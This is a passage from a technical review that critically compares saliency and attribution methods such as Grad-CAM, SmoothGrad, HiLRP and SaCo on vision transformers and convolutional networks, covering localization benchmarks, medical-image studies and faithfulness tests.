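On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scores 1.00 on the boxes and 0.51 on the masks, but the mask score is higher relative to chance. Chance is about 0.6 for the boxes and 0.18 for the masks, so the two scores are 1.6 and 2.8 times chance. No method scored above 0.60 on the masks, so every combination of method and model left at least 40% of the weight outside the object.

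Some of that loss comes from enlarging a coarse grid. If a map highlights only one of Swin-B's 32-pixel cells, bilinear interpolation spreads some of the weight to neighbouring cells and leaves 56% inside the original. The map would then score 0.56 for an object that exactly fills that cell, despite highlighting the right one. The loss is smaller for larger objects.

VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight models under the mask score. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's apparent dominance is largely an artifact of the boxes. That seems right for the three perfect scores, but VarGrad also benefits from using variance, the square of the standard deviation, which concentrates the map's weight where gradients vary most. For example, if an object covers 18% of the picture and the gradients' standard deviation is three times as large inside it as outside, a map of standard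 deviation would put 40% of its weight on the object. VarGrad would put 66% there, although both maps rank the pixels identically.

Plain gradients did poorly on most of the transformers. On ViT-B, the highest point of the gradient map was inside the box on 65% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. Integrated Gradients, input × gradient and rollout all scored 64%. SmoothGrad reached 85% on the same model, so averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image helps locate the object, even though it can't remove the patch grid.

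More computation did not improve localization. Occlusion took 11 seconds per map and averaged 0.84 on the boxes across the eight models, while SmoothGrad took about 0.02 seconds and averaged 0.87. The SmoothGrad timing looks too low, because the method averages several gradients but ran faster than a single-gradient map. LIME, which hides groups of similar neighbouring pixels and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, took 1.5 seconds and also averaged 0.87.

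### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the object's bounding box on 55% of images, less often than a random point, and only 27% of Grad-CAM's weight landed on the object. SmoothGrad and VarGrad both scored 0.92 on the boxes for the same model, so the model responds to the object and the problem is with Grad-CAM.

The map puts 1.5 times as much weight on the object as a uniform map would, so it isn't simply reversed, unlike some of the patch-token maps in Schaffer and colleagues' study. In the published examples, the highlights scatter to the corners and the background.

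Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention makes the final features too similar across the image, which can lead Grad-CAM to produce a sharp peak in the wrong place. In 20 images, they measured how much feature strength varied across the final grid and found a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. Their explanation is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and 20 images is a small sample. The researchers also point out that linear attention gives every location access to the whole image. This can't be a sufficient explanation, because ViT-B has the same access in every layer and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 on it.

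Nishankar and colleagues' September 2026 paper on HiLRP instead attributes this to linear attention, which it says leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. This contradicts the August version, which is more credible because its researchers checked the model's output and found a 7 by 7 grid, the same size as Swin's. Without a grid, Grad-CAM could not have produced the scores that both papers report.

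### Grad-CAM++ and stability

The benchmark also measured stability as the largest change in a map across three slightly altered copies of the image. Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B, at 0.09 (lower is better). But its maps are nearly flat, and a uniform map would never change, so a good stability score means little unless the map also locates something.

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, had the opposite problem. Its instability rose from 0.19 on ResNet-50 to 17.2 on ViT-B, and its box score dropped from 0.97 to 0.49. Where Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all patches equally, Grad-CAM++ gives every patch $i$ a weight

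$$\alpha_i = \frac{f''_i}{2f''_i + f'''_i\sum_j z_j},$$

where $z_j$ is the channel's value at patch $j$, and $f''_i$ and $f'''_i$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to $z_i$. The denominator can pass through zero. If $f''_i$ is 1 and the last term is −1.9, the weight is 10. If a tiny change in the picture moves that term to −2.1, the weight becomes −10.

Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention makes this more likely because every patch affects the class score through the same softmax, so the last term combines many influences that can cancel the first. They say that fewer patches interact with windowed attention, which keeps the denominator away from zero. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ were indeed almost equally stable, at 0.204 and 0.206.

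But the comparison also changed the layer the maps came from. ViT-B was the only model with an attention layer between the chosen tokens and the class score. In Swin-B and the other newer models, the researchers took both maps from the final grid, after all the attention layers. The class score's derivatives with respect to that grid depend only on the classifier that follows, so windowed attention can't be directly responsible for keeping them stable. PVT-v2 doesn't fit the windowed-attention explanation either, because its attention spans the whole image and Grad-CAM++ was stable there. Running both methods on Swin-B from one layer earlier would help separate the effect of windowed attention from the effect of the layer choice.

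A repeat on 100 images confirmed the instability but showed that it varied widely between images. On ViT-B, Grad-CAM++ had a median instability of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a maximum of 523, so a few images account for most of the mean. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ returned a constant map for 78 of the 100 images. The repeat also used a different implementation of Grad-CAM, and plain Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B was 0.27 instead of 1.94. This sevenfold difference between implementations is larger than many of the differences between methods.

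VarGrad did worst on Swin-B, where its mean was 73.5, compared with 0.86 on PVT-v2. A handful of images again dominate the Swin-B mean. The researchers suspect that the added noise interacts with the hard borders of Swin's windows, but they did not test this.

### How far a ranking carries over

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each model by their box scores and correlated the rankings for every pair of models. The mean correlation was 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A method's rank on a convolutional network is therefore a weak guide to choosing a method for a newer transformer.

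The true agreement may be somewhat higher, because the box scores are often too close to rank. On MobileViT-v2, all 11 methods scored between 0.88 and 1.00, and five of them tied at 0.90. Chance decides the order of scores this close, which pulls the correlation towards zero. SmoothGrad had the best average rank across all eight models, but a statistical test could distinguish it only from plain gradients and input × gradient.

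The sample may also be smaller than stated for some models. On PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1, all 33 published box scores end in an even digit. A sample of 50 photographs would produce this pattern because each photograph counts for 0.02 of the score, whereas 1,000 photographs should give odd and even digits about equally often. At a score of 0.90, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 50 photographs and 2 with 1,000.

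Differences between the models can't be attributed to attention alone, because the models also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not separate architecture from size. Size does not seem to have a simple effect. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared five heatmap methods and found that larger models did not consistently produce better-localised explanations.

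Training also affects localization scores. The HiLRP paper includes DeiT-B, which has essentially the same layout as ViT-B but a different training recipe. From ViT-B to DeiT-B, Rollout's box score fell from 0.64 to 0.48, while HiLRP's rose from 0.70 to 0.90. The attention mechanism is the same in both models, yet these changes are as large as many of the differences attributed to architecture in the August benchmark.

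### HiLRP's results and the centred blob

Four of the five authors of the August benchmark wrote the HiLRP paper. It extends the box comparison to ten models, and its full table uses 100 images:

| Model | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | LIME | AttnLRP | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
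| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

HiLRP has the highest average over these eight transformers, 0.91, compared with 0.88 for AttnLRP. It avoids Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT, but it is weak on the original ViT, where its score of 0.70 is not far above the random point. Nishankar and colleagues also say that HiLRP's scores vary least across architectures, but in the table LIME's vary less, from 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.70 to 0.98 for HiLRP.

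Most figures for the older methods match those in the August paper to two decimals, although one paper reports using 1,000 images and the other 100. Among the few that differ, AttnLRP scores 0.83 on ViT-B in the August paper and 0.78 in the September paper. GradientSHAP, a randomized relative of Integrated Gradients, scores 0.86 and 0.64 respectively on EfficientViT-B1. Neither paper explains these discrepancies, so a difference of 0.05 between two methods in these tables is not yet a good reason to prefer one.

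The AttnLRP column also shows a weakness in the box test, because a map's highest point can be in the right place even if its values are meaningless. The researchers used ordinary gradients where AttnLRP has no rule for an operation in a newer model. The relevance that reached the image then added up to zero on PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and both EfficientViTs, and to about three times the logit on Swin-B. These maps no longer divide up the class score as AttnLRP is designed to do, yet they scored between 0.80 and 0.98 on the box test.

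As a control, Nishankar and colleagues scored the same Gaussian blob, centred in the frame, for every photograph. It saturated the Pointing Game and had higher average precision and IoU than every real heatmap method. Those two measures used boxes instead of masks, which favours a broad central shape. Even so, a method can rise in both rankings on these photographs by producing smoother and more central maps, without becoming more sensitive to the image.

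The researchers recommend comparing the share of a map's weight that falls inside the object with the share of the image the object covers. A uniform map scores at chance on this measure, but a centred map keeps some advantage because it puts more weight on centred objects than their area would predict. The August benchmark's mask scores of about three times chance have the same limitation, since the benchmark has no centred control.

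Real methods can beat such a control, though the margin depends on the class. In the equal-area comparison by Tredowicz and colleagues on ViT-B, LeGrad was the most precise of nine attribution methods. It put 98.3% of its marked area inside the box on beagles and 96.5% on school buses, 2.6 and 14.9 points more than the centred disk. Tredowicz and colleagues' own method averaged 79.1% over 20 randomly chosen classes, compared with 72.1% for the disk, and beat the disk on 16 of the 20.

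### Medical images

Medical images could be a harder test, because a lesion may be small and lie away from the centre. Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 to classify pictures from inside the digestive tract, then compared their heatmaps with expert outlines of polyps in 500 new images. The polyps covered 15% of the picture on average, only slightly less than the 18% for objects in ImageNet-S. The researchers required the highest point to fall inside the outline itself, so chance is about 0.15 for both of the first two scores:

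| Model and method | Images | Peak in outline | Weight in outline | IoU of the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 500 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| ViT-B, Grad-CAM | 500 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| ViT-B, rollout | 500 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B, LIME | 50 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B, SHAP | 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Grad-CAM places 0.58 of its weight on the polyp, close to the 0.56 it achieved on ordinary photographs with the same type of model. It again beats rollout, and by a wide margin on this measure. But the two are almost level on IoU, which measures how well the brightest fifth of each map overlaps the polyp. A region of the same size in a random position would score about 0.10. Rollout has a smaller share of its weight on the polyp because it spreads faint attribution over the rest of the picture.

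The best model also depends on the score. The highest point of ResNet-50's map was on the polyp more often, while ViT-B's map had slightly more of its total weight there. LIME did better than rollout on ViT-B in the August benchmark and slightly worse here, but LIME was tested on only 50 images, so this isn't clear evidence that the ranking differs. The study also has no control that uses a fixed blob at the centre of each image, which might do well too because endoscopists often steer the camera towards a polyp.

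Asare and colleagues measured attribution to a small position display that appears in the corner of some pictures and should not matter. Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 gave the display 1.2 times the weight expected from its area, while those for ViT-B gave it 0.7 times. Blacking out the display lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 4.0 for ViT-B, the reverse of what the heatmaps suggested, but neither drop was statistically significant. A third model, MobileViT-S, clearly relied on the display and lost 9.4 points, but the researchers did not measure how much weight its heatmaps put there.

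Two other medical studies favour transformers over convolutional networks, though neither comparison is as clean. *Self-evolving vision transformer for chest X-ray diagnosis through knowledge distillation* (2022) compared a ViT's attention with Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, using 30 X-rays on which a clinician had marked tuberculosis. The mean Dice score (equivalent to F1) was 0.62 for attention and 0.37 for Grad-CAM. The researchers used the threshold that best located the lesions for each model, but they also picked the best-performing attention head, which gave the transformer an advantage that Grad-CAM did not have. The model and the heatmap method also changed together, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

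*A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* (2026) made a fairer comparison by using Grad-CAM on both models. On microscope images of tissue, the highlighted regions overlapped the annotated tissue by 81.5% for a small Swin and 74.1% for ResNet-50. These numbers are much higher than those for polyps, but the two sets aren't comparable without the size of the annotated regions, because almost any map will overlap well with tissue that fills most of an image.

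Some medical papers claim good localization without measuring it. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, describe Grad-CAM as more localized than a gradient-weighted version of rollout on blood cells and breast ultrasound. They compared the maps by eye and with tests that delete or insert pixels, but not against outlines of the cells or lesions. Their deletion scores don't consistently favour Grad-CAM either, since rollout did better on the blood cells for both ViT and Swin.

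In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) compared attention maps with other methods on polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone fractures and implants. They found that the usefulness of attention maps depended on the context. *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules* (2026) treats Grad-CAM on a ViT as a qualitative aid, not a validated way to locate nodules. Before relying on any of these rankings for a new medical task, an evaluator would need expert outlines and a centred control from the same kind of image.

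## Checking that the heatmap describes the model

A segmentation program that never runs the classifier could score well on boundary precision and class separation, so good scores do not show whether the highlighted regions affected the class score. To test this, the evaluator has to change the model or the image and compare the outcome with the heatmap. Each way of doing this has weaknesses, and published tests often give conflicting results about which methods are faithful.

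### Randomizing the weights

If a heatmap describes what a model learned, it should change when the model's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this by comparing the maps from before and after the replacement. The paper illustrates the test with the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation.

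The evaluator can randomize all the layers at once, a single layer while the others stay trained, or one layer after another in a cascade that starts at the classifier. Rank correlation or structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness, then measures how similar the new map is to the original. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM to be independent of the weights. It also describes a companion test that compares the maps with those of a second model trained on shuffled labels.

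The cascade is the most useful version for a ViT. Randomizing the whole model at once changes the attention weights, so even rollout produces a new map and passes. The cascade includes a step where only the classifier is randomized, which leaves rollout's map unchanged even though every class score is now meaningless.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading randomization test to HiT, a ViT designed to be interpretable. The maps before and after randomization had little in common, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, because the test shows only that the weights affect the map. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant et al., 2023) tested heatmap methods for ViT-B/16 on 2,000 photographs, with random noise as a control. The noise ranked first in the randomization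 test because a new random map never resembles the previous one.

Maps can also change for reasons unrelated to learned evidence. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients on a convolutional network fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized, and stayed there. The paper suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a gradient map may change mainly because it has become noise.

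A failure is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images and the task. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients passed. An evaluator should therefore use scenes with more than one object. If the map for such a scene stays the same after full randomization, that is a good reason to reject the method, but a change in the map is only weak evidence in the method's favor.

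### Deletion and insertion

The ordinary deletion test removes the map's highest-scoring regions first, while reversed deletion removes the lowest-scoring regions first. In reversed deletion, a good map keeps the class score high for as long as possible. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring regions first. If insertion and reversed deletion fill the missing regions the same way, they produce the same pictures in opposite orders, so reporting both adds no evidence.

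Highest-first deletion and insertion catch different mistakes. Suppose a picture has three regions, two ears and a carpet, and the "tiger cat" logit is always either 8 or 0. Map X ranks both ears above the carpet. Map Y is worse because it ranks the carpet between the ears.

| What the model needs | Map | Logit during deletion | Logit during insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either ear | X | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 8, 8 |
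| Either ear | Y | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 0, 8, 8, 8 |
| Both ears | X | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 8 |
| Both ears | Y | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 8 |

When one ear is enough, only deletion exposes map Y. When the model needs both, only insertion does.

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten explanation methods with a random map, using three ViTs and three image sets. The random map did about as well as the real methods on the usual deletion scores, and sometimes beat Chefer's method.

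The maps' granularity may explain this. Deleting a random 10% of the pixels in a 224-pixel image removes about 26 of the 256 pixels in each of the 196 patches. Deleting the same area as whole patches removes about 20 patches and leaves the other 176 intact. The scattered holes may well disrupt the model more, even though the random map contains no information. A fair random control for a patch-level method should therefore remove whole patches in random order.

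The same effect could explain why Integrated Gradients, whose maps are speckled, did best of all the methods on the three highest-first scores and worst on the lowest-first score. Scattered holes in the image hurt the model's predictions in either order, which improves the highest-first scores and worsens the lowest-first score. Subtracting one curve from the other, as Achtibat and colleagues did for AttnLRP, cancels much of the damage common to both orders.

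Studies also differ in what they put in place of the deleted pixels. Wu and colleagues used the average colour of each image, while others use black, blur or random values. With any of these, the model may react to the replacement instead of the missing evidence. In one example from Wu and colleagues, deleting 30% of the pixels lowered the probability of the predicted class by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by Chefer's method, raw attention or a random map. All three got high deletion scores because the probability could fall little further over the rest of the curve.

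If a map traces a cat perfectly, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, and the model may recognise the shape. Hesse and colleagues describe this as information leakage, since the deletion adds information about the class. This leakage could make a map with precise boundaries look less faithful than a ragged one.

One older remedy, ROAR, retrains the model on pictures with the highlighted regions removed, so that such pictures are no longer unfamiliar to it. But each heatmap method then needs its own retrained model, and these models can learn to classify pictures from the shapes of the removed regions.

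### Training the model on deleted blocks

Hesse and colleagues fine-tune the model on images with parts deleted, and they choose those parts without using the heatmap. They divide each image into 16 equal blocks and fine-tune for 30 epochs on ImageNet, with one randomly chosen block blanked out in half of the training images. The blocks have the same positions in every image, so the holes contain no information about the class. The same fine-tuned model can then be used to compare all the heatmap methods.

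To score a method, they blank out each of the 16 blocks in turn and record the drop in the target logit. They also sum the map's attribution inside each block. The score is the rank correlation between the drops and the sums, averaged over ImageNet's evaluation images. The test pictures contain either no hole or one hole, in the same proportions as the training pictures.

Fine-tuning raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on intact images from 81.4% to 82.7%. With the most damaging block blanked out, accuracy was 57.9% for the original model and 64.6% for the fine-tuned one. The remaining loss is more likely to come from missing evidence than from the model's unfamiliarity with blanked-out images.

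Maps for ViT-B/16 generally scored lower than maps for ResNet-50, while maps for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, scored higher. The methods ranked in a fairly stable order across the models. Chefer's method and a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over uniform baseline images did best on the ViT. Rollout ranked in the middle even though it ignores the target class, so this test can't replace one for class separation.

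Hesse and colleagues give exact scores for ResNet-50, which show how much the choice of test matters:

| Method | Step-by-step deletion | One block, original model | One block, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform baselines | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
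| The same, with absolute values | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Grad-CAM leads by a wide margin in ordinary deletion but loses its lead after fine-tuning. Taking absolute values helps in step-by-step deletion but halves the score in the block test, so the sign contains information about the model. SmoothGrad had the best average rank for locating objects in the August 2026 benchmark, but here it lowers the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients, apparently because it removes some of the evidence along with the noise.

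Step-by-step deletion normally uses one heatmap, computed on the intact image, until almost nothing is left. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the heatmap after every deletion, the signed versions of Integrated Gradients and input × gradient moved to the top of the ranking. The original heatmap may be a poor guide to an image that has lost half of its content.

The best score among the standard methods on ResNet-50 was 0.26. For a single image, a rank correlation over 16 blocks has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{15} = 0.26$ by chance, but the average over tens of thousands of images is very precise, so the agreement is weak but not due to chance. BagNet, which classifies small pieces of the image separately and adds up the results, reached 0.80.

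The choice of fill made little difference once the model had trained with it. The ranking with blank blocks correlated at 0.99 with the ranking with random blocks and at 0.96 with the ranking with blurred blocks.

The test has three main limits. Each block in a 224-pixel image is 56 pixels wide, or three and a half ViT-Base patches, so the score doesn't measure boundary precision. With 64 smaller blocks, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. Deleting one block at a time also misses evidence that appears twice, just as occlusion does with the cat's ears.

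Fine-tuning also produces a slightly different model from the one people use. It changed ResNet-50's probability for the target class by 0.049 on average, while ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differed by 0.133. Hesse and colleagues ran such comparisons only on convolutional networks, so anyone fine-tuning a ViT should repeat them.

### A coefficient that uses the size of the scores

Deletion tests use only how a map ranks the regions. If a map gives the cat's face 100 times the score of its tail, the test result is the same as if the ratio were 1.01. The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), which Wu and colleagues proposed for ViTs, takes the sizes of the scores into account.

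SaCo sorts the pixels by attribution and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, normally ten. It removes one group at a time, restoring the others, and records the drop $d_i$ in the predicted class's probability. With $s_i$ as the total attribution of group $i$, ordered from highest to lowest, the coefficient is

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } d_i \ge d_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

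Each pair of groups counts for or against the map, in proportion to the difference in attribution. For example, let three groups have attributions of 6, 3 and 1:

| Drops in probability | Groups 1 and 2 | Groups 1 and 3 | Groups 2 and 3 | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | +3 | +5 | +2 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | +3 | +5 | −2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | −3 | +5 | +2 | 0.4 |

The second and third rows each have one pair in the wrong order, but the third loses more because the map's values for that pair are further apart. A random map has an expected score of zero, which gives SaCo a natural baseline that the usual deletion scores lack.

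The main results are averages over ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B on ImageNet. They include ATTCAT, another method that scores tokens:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer's later method, without LRP | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer's method | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Partial LRP | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Last layer's attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
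| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Standard LRP | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

No method scored close to 1. Adding class gradients to the last layer's attention raised its score from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining all the layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25. Doing both raised it to 0.46.

The ranking depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT places sixth with five groups and second with 20. The grouping also puts speckled maps at a disadvantage. With Integrated Gradients, each group contains about 5,000 pixels scattered over much of the picture, so removing any one group does similar damage. Hesse and colleagues' test instead adds up attribution within solid blocks, where the speckle can cancel out. In that test, a version of Integrated Gradients tied for the best score on ViT-B/16.

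SaCo uses the sizes of the attributions but not the sizes of the drops, so drops of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02 would give the same 0.6 as drops ten times as large. Equal drops count in the map's favour, so any uneven map would score 1 if no deletion changed the prediction. The pictures with a tenth of their pixels missing are still unfamiliar to the model. SaCo's published results cover only ViTs with global attention, as Nishankar and colleagues point out, so its ranking may not hold for designs such as Swin.

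### Faithfulness Correlation and noise

Faithfulness Correlation is a common score that uses random sets of pixels. For each set $S_k$, it replaces the pixels with a fill and compares the drop in the class score with the attribution the map gave them:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \mathrm{corr}_k\Big(\sum_{p\in S_k} A_p,\; f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S_k})\Big).$$

In the August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found that every combination of method and model had an average score between −0.072 and 0.085. Scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank above others across the models, gave $p = 0.57$, so the differences between methods could easily have arisen by chance.

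This is unsurprising given the settings. Each set contained 224 of the 50,176 pixels, or about one pixel per ViT-Base patch. Changing so few scattered pixels hardly affects the model, and the attribution sums probably differ little from set to set. The researchers also used only 20 sets per image, instead of their software's default of 100, to limit the computation needed for the slowest methods. With 20 sets, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, which matches the value measured in the benchmark.

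Even the averages look like noise from a small sample. The 90 published averages have a standard deviation of about 0.031. Chance alone would produce about 0.007 with the stated 1,000 images and about 0.033 with 50. Either the methods differ slightly, in ways that change from model to model, or some samples were much smaller than stated, as the same benchmark's box scores also suggest.

The September paper on HiLRP, by largely the same authors, reports the same range and spread over 118 combinations, so it isn't an independent replication. The tiny pixel sets explain the result better than Nishankar and colleagues' suggestion in that paper that the models are so robust to masking that hiding an important region barely changes the logit. ResNet-50's averages were just as close to zero, and in Hesse and colleagues' study, blanking out one well-chosen block lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by more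 than 23 percentage points. Using larger, connected regions and several hundred sets per image would test the score more fairly.

Nishankar and colleagues also computed the Faithfulness Estimate, which deletes pixels in order of attribution, 448 at a time, instead of at random. It came closer to separating the methods, with $p = 0.011$, or 0.055 after correcting for testing five scores. But the signs varied, with Grad-CAM scoring 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

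### Disagreement between faithfulness scores

Stassin and colleagues computed six faithfulness scores for the same maps of ViT-B/16 and found that the scores' rankings of the methods barely agreed. The average Faithfulness Correlation differed by only 0.029 between the best and worst real methods, compared with 0.279 for the Faithfulness Estimate. They studied 14 scores in total, including some for stability and complexity. Only two gave similar rankings, and both measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly.

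Part of this disagreement may come from how the paper interprets the scores. Two of the six metrics, pixel flipping and selectivity, delete the highest-ranked regions first and compute the area under the curve. A low area indicates a good map in both cases, but the paper treats a high area as good for pixel flipping and a low area as good for selectivity. Two methods could therefore swap places between these metrics only because one score is interpreted backwards.

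When Wu and colleagues ranked single images, SaCo's correlations with four deletion scores were only 0.18 to 0.22, while those four had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. With agreement this low, averaging the scores into one "faithfulness" number would hide what each measured, though the correlations don't show which score is right. The average would also depend on the scores' scales.

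The studies even disagree about random maps, which did badly on all six scores used by Stassin and colleagues but well on several used by Wu and colleagues. An evaluator should therefore include a random map in every test, with the same software, fill and deletion size as the real methods. If the random map does as well as a real method, the test can't support that method.

### Adding up the map

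The conservation check needs no altered pictures, only the map's total divided by the logit. Nishankar and colleagues computed this ratio on 100 images for HiLRP and for AttnLRP with ordinary gradients in place of its missing rules:

| Model | AttnLRP with missing rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
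| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Exact conservation would give 1. The zeros come from normalization layers, whose output stays the same when all their inputs double. For such a function, $g(tx) = g(x)$ for every positive $t$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = 0,$$

so input × gradient always adds up to nothing. Such a map can still contain large positive and negative values, which is how AttnLRP could score 0.80 or more in the box test on these models.

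HiLRP avoids the collapse, but its maps don't account for the full logit either. On EfficientViT-B1, for a "tiger cat" logit of 8, the pixel relevances would add up to only about 1. A patch with a relevance of 0.5 would then account for about half of the map's total relevance but a sixteenth of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to the γ-rule in the first layers, and on EfficientViT-B2 the total also depends on the value of γ.

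The check is good at finding broken implementations, but a correct total is weak evidence of faithfulness, since useless rules can conserve relevance too.

### Agreement with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are regions of the image, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the class score when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The evaluator reveals the regions one by one and credits each with the change it causes. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

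$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ regions.

When either of the cat's ears is enough for a score of 8, the first ear to appear gets 8 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each ear has a Shapley value of 4. Occlusion would have given both ears 0. If the model needs both ears, the second to appear gets the 8, and each value is again 4. Shapley values share credit sensibly in both cases but don't distinguish between them.

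Computing them exactly requires $2^n$ runs of the model, so Nishankar and colleagues sampled 64 random orders for each of 50 images. They then computed the rank correlation between these values and each heatmap over the same regions:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
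| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06, so HiLRP and Grad-CAM are indistinguishable on the first two models, and only the gap on EfficientViT-B2 is clear. That gap is consistent with Grad-CAM's failure to locate objects on the same model, which makes large bounding boxes a less likely explanation for the failure.

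The comparison leaves out the original ViT and uses only 50 images. The reference values also share the deletion test's main problem, because calculating them requires replacing hidden regions with a fill, and most of the images used in the calculation have many regions hidden. Repeating the calculation with a second fill would show how much the values depend on the choice of fill.

### Pictures with known evidence

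With artificial images, the experimenter can decide which part of the image is evidence for the answer. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* trained one model to name the shape in an image and another to name the digit beside it. Both models were given the same images, so a useful map had to highlight the shape for the first model and the digit for the second. The maps did so, and they also differed from those of a random model.

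FunnyBirds (Hesse et al., 2023) is a dataset of computer-generated birds. The experimenter can render the same bird without its beak or a wing and record the change in the class score. Removing a part this way leaves no grey hole in the image, and the model has seen incomplete birds in training. The change in score also shows which parts this particular model uses. We can't learn this from the rule for generating the images, because if every bird with a red beak also has a long tail, a model may rely on either.

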